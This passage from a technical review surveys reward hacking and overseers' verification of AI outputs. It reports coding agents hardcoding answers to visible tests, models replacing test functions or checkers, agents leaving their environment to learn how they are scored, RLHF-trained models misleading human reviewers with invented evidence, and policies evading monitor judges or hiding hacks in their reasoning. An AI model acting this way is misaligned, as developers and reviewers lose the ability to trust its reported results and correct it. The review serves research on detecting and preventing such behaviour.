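Dwork and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, *Thresholdout*, to slow the leak of information from the held-out set. The developer can use the held-out set only through the algorithm. When the developer submits a quantity to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two results differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training result, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with noise added and subtracts 1 from a budget $B$. It stops answering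 when the budget runs out.

The noise is large enough that replacing any single held-out example would hardly change the probability of any answer, a property called *differential privacy*. The answers therefore contain very little information about particular examples, so a later classifier cannot be fitted to the quirks of those examples.

The guarantee covers $m$ measurements, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true value until $B$ of the measurements have overfitted the training set, if the number of held-out examples is at least

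$$n = C\,\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

for some constant $C$. The total number of measurements appears only inside a logarithm, so it can grow exponentially with $n$. The number that overfit can grow only a little more slowly than $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method for confirming scientific hypotheses, names this limit on bad hypotheses as a weakness of the approach.

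The constant is a bigger obstacle for anyone with a few hundred tests. With the values in the proof, if ten of a thousand measurements were overfitted, it would take about 17 million held-out examples to keep every answer within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those values for direct use. In their experiment they used a threshold of 0.04 and much less noise, and the method still worked with 10,000 examples. On the random data, it reported accuracies within about 4 points of the truth. When they made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

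A cruder method from the same work returns only an alarm or no alarm, and needs far fewer examples. If a thousand candidates set off at most two alarms, there are only about 500,000 possible sequences of answers that a developer could have reacted to. With 1,000 held-out examples, the chance that a candidate fixed in advance scores more than 10 points from its true value is at most 4 in a billion. Multiplying by the number of sequences gives a chance of at most about 0.2% for any one candidate chosen in response to earlier answers. The drawback is that the developer never learns the true score, only that something is wrong.

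Both methods suit selection better than reward. A training run uses thousands of verdicts and optimises towards whatever passes, so it would soon exhaust any budget for overfitting. Both methods also assume that the held-out examples are a random sample of what matters. They and freshly drawn random tests protect against overfitting to chance features of that sample through repeated use, but none of them can add a requirement that the check is missing.

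### Patches that deleted the problem

Automated program repair was the first field to face this problem at full scale. A repair tool receives a program with a bug and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The best-known early tool, GenProg, deletes code or copies it in from elsewhere in the program, keeps the variants that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

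Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined all 414 reported patches and found that only 110 produced the right output on the tests they had supposedly passed. The rest had been accepted because of faults in the test software. For the image library libtiff, for instance, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program had ended without reporting an error, and did not check the image.

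Of the 110 patches that did pass, 5 were correct, and these covered only two of the bugs, so the hacked share was 95%. In 104 cases the patch amounted to deleting some code or leaving a function early. Often only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass. One such patch left a compression program unable to unpack ordinary files. This is the software equivalent of the empty room, and GenProg was not trained to do it. It made random edits and counted how many tests passed.

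Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg, which can write new code, found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2.

Stricter tests can remove the reward for wrong answers, but the optimiser must also be able to find right ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test software, added tests that exposed each of GenProg's wrong patches, and ran the repair tool again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. This is probably because GenProg could not express most of the correct patches. A later tool could in principle express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could do so for only three of those.

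### Two independent test suites

Qi and colleagues wrote their extra tests after seeing the patches. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) made a cleaner comparison, using two test suites that existed before the patches. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a first-year programming course. For each program, the instructor had written 6 to 9 tests from the assignment's requirements. Smith and colleagues added a second suite of 6 to 10 tests, mostly generated by a program, that together exercised every branch of a model solution. They gave a repair tool one suite and scored its patches with the other.

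Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, each made 62,240 repair attempts guided by the instructor's tests. GenProg produced a patch in 26% of attempts, and TrpAutoRepair, which makes a single random edit, produced one in 31%. Every patch passed all the tests the tool had been given, but the median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests.

Giving the tools only part of the instructor's suite made the patches worse. Patches guided by the generated tests also did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches guided by the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. The two held-out suites may differ in difficulty, but this suggests that tests written from the requirements guide a search better than tests derived from one solution's code. TrpAutoRepair often made programs worse if they had passed most tests to begin with.

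The final programs written by the students in the course also overfitted to the instructor's tests, although the students never saw those tests. Each time they submitted their work, a grading system told them how many tests it had run and how many had passed, and their grade was proportional to the number passed. They could resubmit as often as they liked until the deadline. Neither tool overfitted significantly less than the students did.

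These programs were 13 to 24 lines long and had so few held-out tests that a single failure moves a score by 10 points or more. But Le, Thung and colleagues later also found overfitting in tools that derive patches from logical constraints instead of editing code at random.

### Coding agents that build whole systems

Current coding agents can write much larger programs than any of these, often with nobody reading the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can be trusted in that situation. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, and has to build a complete system. The systems range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

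The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. A reference program for each task passes both suites. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

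Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Under most settings, the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished good systems from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely, and weaker models usually had larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Claude Code's gap averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method.

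Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Code length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it does not reliably predict the gap for a single project.

Four of the programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
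| C compiler made of stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Real C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The program in the first row recognised the visible test programs and returned outputs that the agent had prepared in advance, without compiling anything. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search method kept whichever candidate scored higher on the visible tests. Choosing by the held-out score would have kept the real compiler, but it would also have turned the held-out suite into a selection test.

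Such deliberate exploits were rare. The database is more typical. Each of its features worked alone, but the routines did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and held-out scores a "reward hacking gap", which is too broad. If each feature works 90% of the time and a held-out test needs three of them, a program with independent faults and no exploits will pass 73% of those tests and have a gap of 17 points. A program that fails every test has no gap. The gap measures how much the visible score overstates the system's quality, but finding the cause requires reading the code.

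Half of the held-out tests in the last row were not hidden from the model that wrote the compiler. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a public collection of C programs, the GCC torture suite, as its guide. The compiler was known to pass that suite, which supplied 150 of the 299 held-out tests. If it passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The torture suite contains only valid programs.

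### Longer searches and wider tests

The average gap stayed above zero however long the agents searched, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. In an earlier study by the same team, which *SpecBench* reprints, agents tried to speed up small routines for graphics processors. They saw only how fast each routine ran alone. The private measure was how fast a whole model trained with the routine built in. The gap between the success rates on the two measures rose from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

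Here too, reward hacking probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A routine can be faster without measurably shortening a long training run if it accounts for little of the total time. The gap's growth is stronger evidence of reward hacking than its size, because it suggests that later improvements mostly affected the visible measure.

Zhao and colleagues also added the harder kind of test, which combines features, to the visible suite and kept the held-out suite fixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The extra tests seem to help when an agent can build the right structure but has had no reason to, which is consistent with GenProg's failure to benefit from better tests.

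On short tasks, a leaky visible suite can be much less harmful, as Zhang found when training small models on MBPP. The original and additional tests did not overlap on 313 of the 378 problems, so the additional tests gave a fairly independent measurement. Short functions are also unlikely to have parts that work separately but fail when combined.

### When the hidden test is wrong

The held-out result may not be the better one, although all these comparisons treat it that way. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

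That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had picked ones with frequent failures. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score no more than 84%. A higher score could mean that the model remembers the expected fixes, which would let it pass tests that reject other correct ones. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "flawed" in September 2026.

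The damage a flawed test does depends on how it is used. In a final test, it lowers scores and can change which of two models ranks higher. When developers use it to select models, it favours those that share the test writer's habits, and when they use it as a reward, it trains models to adopt those habits. Developers can catch some of these errors by reading the cases where a visible and a held-out test disagree, without assuming which one is right.

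### Keeping the tests out of reach

Scores leak information slowly, but a model or program that can reach the tests directly doesn't need them. GenProg's repairs of the programming language PHP are an early example. The script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the test software ran it with the patched copy, so a bad patch could change its own test result. Of the 196 PHP patches that GenProg accepted, only 29 passed when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly. GenProg had no representation of the test script. It found the flaw by making random changes and keeping those that scored well.

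Capable agents can search for such openings more directly. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained models exploited the software that ran their tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation had gone outside their assigned environment, apparently to learn how they would be scored.

The held-out tests therefore have to be isolated as well as secret. The tests, expected answers and stored results should be kept on a system that neither the model nor its code can reach, including through project histories or a network connection. One process should run the submitted code, and a separate process that the code cannot influence should compare the output with the expected result. For PHP, that would have meant running the test script with an unmodified copy of PHP.

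## Does human review catch what automatic checks miss?

Even a hidden, well-isolated test checks only what its author wrote into it. Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody listed in advance, such as a bedroom that has all the right furniture but feels like a waiting room. In software, they can judge whether a change solves the user's actual problem, whether other programmers will understand it, and whether it disrupts something that no test covers.

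### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

In many software projects, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the main code. Comparing these decisions with test results gives an idea of how much the tests miss.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made a small comparison of this kind, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, which came from the programmers who had originally done the work. It passed them 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Eleven of these had failed the tests anyway, so the reviewers and the tests disagreed on only four. The table shows how many submissions had each problem:

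| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests made little difference except on the first problem, although four submissions are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission mergeable, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original programmers had taken.

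In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which work was by people and which by models. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%.

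After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn to 43 for the testing tool pytest. Maintainers rejected patches for not fixing the reported problem, breaking other code, being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passes had poor code quality, so the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose.

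Most of these faults are probably omissions rather than tricks. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and METR expects better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

Maintainers rarely judged a patch valid when it had failed the tests. They looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests among the problems that models often failed.

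### Reviewers are partial verifiers too

The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that had already been merged, which suggests that human verdicts are also unreliable. When those verdicts are part of the reward, as in Zhou and colleagues' combined reward, training also rewards the policy for exploiting the reviewers' errors.

In an early example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). A reward model trained on these choices scored everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. OpenAI's blog post about the work describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.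 The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. More reviewers watching the original view would probably have made the same mistake.

That was an anecdote, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which applied the same general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. They tested two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

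Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write and run their own tests, and all reviewers earned more for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions, and the reviewers did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Reviewers' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
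|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the reviewers ended up being wrong more than half the time. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments whose flaws were hard to spot.

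Wen and colleagues used automatic tests, rather than human reviewers, to reward the model on programming tasks. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' own tests but were still partly wrong. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. A model can therefore learn to mislead reviewers by exploiting an automatic check that misses similar errors.

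The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, so slower review would probably have caught more errors. But a developer with thousands of outputs to check has to limit the time spent on each.

### How much people can review

The share of outputs that people can review is

$$\text{share reviewed} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{minutes each works per day}}{\text{outputs per day} \times \text{minutes per review}}.$$

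Suppose a system produces 8,000 accepted layouts a day, and five reviewers each work for six hours. At ten minutes per layout, they can review 180, or 2.25%. Reviewing all 8,000 would take 223 people. At three minutes per layout, the five reviewers can cover 600, or 7.5%.

Reviewers may find more hacks in total by working faster, even though they miss a larger share of those they examine. If 5% of the layouts are hacks, and reviewers recognise 80% of them in ten minutes but only 35% in three, they find about 7 a day at the slower pace and about 10 at the faster one. At either pace, more than 97% of the 400 daily hacks go undetected. Reviewers also wrongly approve about 20 hacks a day at the faster pace, compared with about 2 at the slower one. These errors matter if developers use the verdicts as training labels.

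*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that faced this problem when its engineers began using AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. If each review took 20 minutes, developers who reviewed as many pull requests as they submitted would have gone from about 7 hours of reviewing a month to nearly 15.

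The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Combined with the growth in pull requests, this meant that roughly nine times as many as before received no human review. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI grew from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

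He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that were reverted fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the lost reviews may therefore have added little. But these measures would miss bugs that nobody had noticed yet and hard-to-maintain code.

The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in AI projects reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without an explicit review.

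### Using human labels to calibrate a check

People can label a few hundred outputs, and developers can use the labels to correct an automatic check that grades the rest. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for an image generator whose prompts ask for coloured shapes in particular arrangements, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. A program finds the shapes in the pixels and checks each requirement. Some of its rules depend on human perception, such as where red turns into pink or how close two shapes must be to count as touching. The researchers used 3,947 human decisions to set these limits during development.

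They then froze the program and had people label 512 new images. Each image tested one requirement, and one person labelled it without seeing the program's verdict. The program matched 454 of the 508 clear labels, or 89.4%. The researchers then used these labels to adjust the program, and the adjusted version matched 481 of them, or 94.7%.

The researchers had already seen the 54 disagreements and adjusted the program in response, so the second figure is not independent evidence. Some adjustments may have corrected a general fault, such as a badly placed colour boundary, but others may fit only these images or one person's labelling mistakes. The first figure is a fair test of the older version only. The researchers report no fresh human audit of the adjusted program, which they used to score all their results. They could have adjusted it on half of the labels and tested it on the other half,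 though the margin of error would have been almost 4 points.

Even 94.7% may be too low when a prompt has many requirements. If the program judges each of twelve requirements correctly 94.7% of the time, independently, it gets all twelve right only about 52% of the time. Many of those errors would not change the overall verdict, because one failed requirement is enough to fail the image, whatever the program decides about the others.

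A separate human comparison gives better evidence that training on this reward was useful. On 160 ordinary prompts outside the benchmark, people preferred the trained model's images to the original model's 71.6% of the time. People can also see side effects that the program does not detect. In one example, the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, a style that suits a test made of coloured shapes. Adding a second training reward brought the shading back.

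### Which outputs to review

When people cannot review every output, developers have to choose between sampling at random and focusing on suspicious outputs. Suppose a verifier accepts 10,000 outputs, including 300 hacks of a familiar kind, 100 hacks of a new kind that reviewers would recognise, and 50 hacks that look correct to people. A separate monitor flags 240 of the familiar hacks and 200 good outputs, but none of the other 150 hacks.

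| Outputs reviewed | Reviews | Familiar hacks found | New hacks found | Convincing hacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Random sample | 440 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Flagged outputs only | 440 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Half flagged, half random from the rest | 440 | 121 | 2 | 0 |

Reviewing every output would miss hacks that look correct to people, and in practice it would miss others because reviewers would have to hurry. Reviewing a random sample misses most hacks of every kind, but it lets developers estimate how common the recognisable ones are. If reviewers find none in 300 random outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that recognisable hacks make up less than about 1% of all outputs. How much penalising the few hacks found would reduce the rest depends on the audit rate and the training method.

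Reviewers find the most hacks per hour when they check only flagged outputs, but they miss every hack the monitor misses. The number they find is therefore a poor guide to how many remain, as it was with the Qwen Team's monitor. Developers can spend most of the review time on flagged outputs and the rest on a random sample of unflagged ones, which is the only part of the review that can reveal a new kind of hack.

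Another option is to have people review the cases on which automatic judges disagree. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Christiano and colleagues selected the clips for which an ensemble of models disagreed most about what people would prefer. This focuses human effort on cases where the models are uncertain, but it misses hacks that all the models overrate. The robot hand may have been such a case, since from that camera the trick looked like a real grasp.

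None of these ways of choosing outputs helps reviewers catch hacks that look correct to them. That requires more time or different evidence, such as a second camera angle for the robot hand or harder tests for a program. Developers can review a small random sample this way even when doing so for every output is impractical.

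## Does blocking known hacks change what the model learns?

When reviewers find a new hack, developers can add a check that catches it and continue training. The model may then learn the task, find another hack, or stop hacking without getting any better at the task. Researchers have to measure both hacking and real task performance to tell these outcomes apart.

### A model that replaced its own tests

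*Steering RL Training*, by Wong and others, does this with the LeetCode environment that the targeted-audit experiments also used. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, earns 3.5 points for a pass and 0.5 for a correctly formatted answer that fails. It can pass by defining the test function itself.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Even so, hacking became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps in every unprotected run. On evaluation problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

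Wong and others tested two ways to use a monitor that flags suspected hacks. A *penalty* takes 3 points from a flagged answer, while *screening* leaves the answer out of the training update. The monitor used the exact label, a language-model judge, or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They also tested *inoculation prompting*, which asks the model to hack during training and drops the request afterwards. Each setting had three runs. Below, "clean model" means one trained without the loophole.

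| Intervention | Hacking | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels, penalty | about 0% | above the clean model |
| Exact labels, screening | 0.9% | above the clean model |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | higher than with the judge |
| Probe, screening | one of three runs hacked | higher than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | largely suppressed | significantly reduced |
| Judge, screening | two of three runs hacked | significantly reduced |
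| Inoculation prompting | varied widely between runs | lowest with the most protective prompt |

The result with exact labels is good evidence for the optimistic view. When every hack lost the model 3 points, it learned more programming than a model trained without the loophole, though nobody has explained why.

Screening was less reliable because, even with exact labels, it removed only the hacks and left in the training data correct answers that also replaced the tests. Attempts to replace the tests became more common, and hacks then slowly increased too, although training never reinforced one directly.

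### Monitors that do not know the hack

Developers rarely have exact labels, and results from three runs can be misleading. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten runs per setting and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. This time, the model hacked in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or judge. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

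The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the monitors had different information. In the first, the probe was trained on examples of hacks from the same environment, and the judge's instructions described replacing the test function. In the second, the standard probe was trained on other datasets, and the judge received only a general description of reward hacking. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unprotected runs, it suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. A monitor can therefore work much better against hacks that developers have already collected examples of than against other hacks.

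The kind of error a monitor makes also matters. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy by flipping exact labels at random. The simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors with similar or higher accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the policy to learn.

Suppose such a monitor is right with probability $a$, and a flag costs 3 points. A hack then earns $3.5 - 3a$ on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$, so honesty pays more when

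$$s > 2(1-a).$$

With 90% accuracy, an honest attempt earns more than a hack once the model's success rate exceeds 20%, which is about how often the untrained model solved its training problems. At that accuracy and a success rate of 35%, an honest attempt earns 1.25 and a hack 0.8. With 70% accuracy, the threshold rises to 60%. The calculation leaves out both the effects of GRPO's normalisation and answers that combine an honest attempt with a replaced test function.

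Easier problems also reduced hacking, even without a monitor. All unprotected runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. GRPO gives a hack a smaller advantage when more answers in its group are correct. The improvement mostly persisted when the researchers extended the runs on the easier set to 800 steps.

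Real monitors have systematic errors, and policies learned to exploit them. In the runs with the standard judge, answers increasingly included material that made hacks look legitimate. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. So replacing the judge after training, or adding the others to a panel, would have recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

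The models' internal activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. This happened mostly after hacking had become common, so the shift did not cause the initial failure. The shift also does not necessarily mean that the policy learned to evade the probe, since training on many hacked answers could by itself change how a model represents them.

A heavier penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem. With weak or infrequent penalties, the policy could still increase its reward by using the original hack. Stronger penalties suppressed the hack more often, but they also made the monitor a larger part of the reward, so the policy could gain more by evading it. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs degenerated until almost all their answers were wrong.

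Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, lower flagging thresholds, and either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In a medical chat task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both versions reduced hacking to the clean model's rate. Performance didn't change with the judge and fell by 1.2 points with the probe. In a biography-writing task, where the hack was to invent facts, the stronger judge suppressed hacking, but the probe reduced it by only about 9 points. The researchers conclude that no method removed hacking completely without affecting performance, although the stronger judge came close in the medical task.

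### From one hack to another

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies displacement more directly in six toy environments, with a 135-million-parameter model. Each hack has a version the monitor can detect and one it cannot. Penalties failed to suppress the undetectable version. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this failure, so the result shows that a penalty can leave a hack in place, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

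One response is to keep updating the penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a system that looks for new exploits in the policy's outputs during training and penalises them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, Dynalize allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours did not prevent hacking, and its accuracy on ordinary test data rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%.

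Dynalize can penalise a hack only after the policy has produced it. This may be acceptable when early hacks are harmless and easy to recognise, but not when a single successful hack could do serious damage.

Telling the model not to hack takes less work than blocking known hacks, but is less effective. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking in four models but did not prevent it. Under the prohibitions, the models' written reasoning often concealed or disguised the hacks.

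### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

A model may already know a hack when reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced this in *Countdown-Code*, using the arithmetic environment described earlier, where the model can change either the problem or the program that checks the answer.

OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the automatic check, as developers commonly do when filtering training data. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. When o4-mini could not solve a problem, it had sometimes altered the check.

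Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the examples first, two that had previously resisted, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning and over 96% in the final evaluation. Fine-tuning alone had barely raised their hacking rate, so a test before reinforcement learning could easily have missed the problem. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked, which suggests that a model's earlier training matters too.

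The examples also influenced which hack the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, almost always replaced the checking function. A smaller Qwen model, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead.

The models learned more than the original exploit. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and counted solutions that relied on answers copied from the visible tests or on hardcoded results. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of such hacks rose from 3% before training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model identified the hacks, with moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

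EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found similar transfer after fine-tuning models on some exploits and testing them on others. The GPT-OSS models hacked the unfamiliar verifiers more often whether or not the prompt asked them to, while the Qwen models did so only when asked.

Blocking the original hack can also reduce hacking on other tasks. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised tampering in Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. This is the best evidence in this report that a penalty can teach something more general than avoiding one exploit, but it comes from one model and a task where a program could detect every forbidden edit.

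The penalty was fairly mild. A correct answer earned 1, a hack earned between 0.25 and 0.75, and a failure earned 0. If a group contains five correct answers and three hacks worth 0.5, the average reward is 0.81, so GRPO discourages the hacks. But if no answer in the group is correct, GRPO reinforces the hacks. Partial penalties therefore depend on the model finding enough correct answers.

Removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning worked even better. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the share of correct answers reached about 78%, the highest of any method tested. Instructions that prohibited tampering also suppressed hacking, but they lowered the share of correct answers to zero in the stricter version and to nearly 40% in the milder one.

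### Staying close to the starting model

Developers can limit how far training moves the policy, which doesn't require them to recognise every hack. They usually do this by penalising KL divergence from the starting model. All of Wong and colleagues' runs used such a penalty, but it did not prevent hacking at the strength they used. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared different strengths and found that a heavier penalty also restrains useful learning.

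*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, uses the chi-squared divergence instead. For a starting distribution $\mu_0$ and a trained distribution $\mu$,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\mu_0(x)} - 1.$$

This sum penalises a large rise in anything the starting model rarely does. If a model's hacking rate rises from 0.09% to 50%, the chi-squared divergence is at least 277 and the KL divergence is at least 2.8. If its rate of correct answers rises from 20% to 40%, the minimums are only 0.25 and 0.10. The hack requires about 1,100 times as much chi-squared divergence as the improvement, but only about 27 times as much KL divergence.

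The method comes with a guarantee if the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the starting policy. With each reward's gain expressed in its own standard deviations under that policy,

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

The square root is the most the policy could have gained from the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. With $\rho$ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35. With the same proxy gain and a divergence of 4, the true reward could have fallen slightly.

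This is consistent with the earlier proof that regularisation cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct outputs. The correlation is information about the true reward that the verifier's verdicts do not provide, so someone has to measure it, for example by auditing the starting policy's outputs. A higher average reward could also still come with more hacks of some kind.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to *occupancy*, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and acts in a given way there. Comparing only the probabilities of individual actions can miss large effects. For example, one slightly different turn of the steering wheel can put a car on another road for the rest of its journey. In their experiments, occupancy penalties led to higher true reward in every environment. The usual action-based penalties were hard to tune in some of them, because settings that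 prevented hacking also allowed little improvement.

Like the quantiliser, the limit restricts rare correct methods as much as rare hacks, so it suits tasks that the starting model already does reasonably well.

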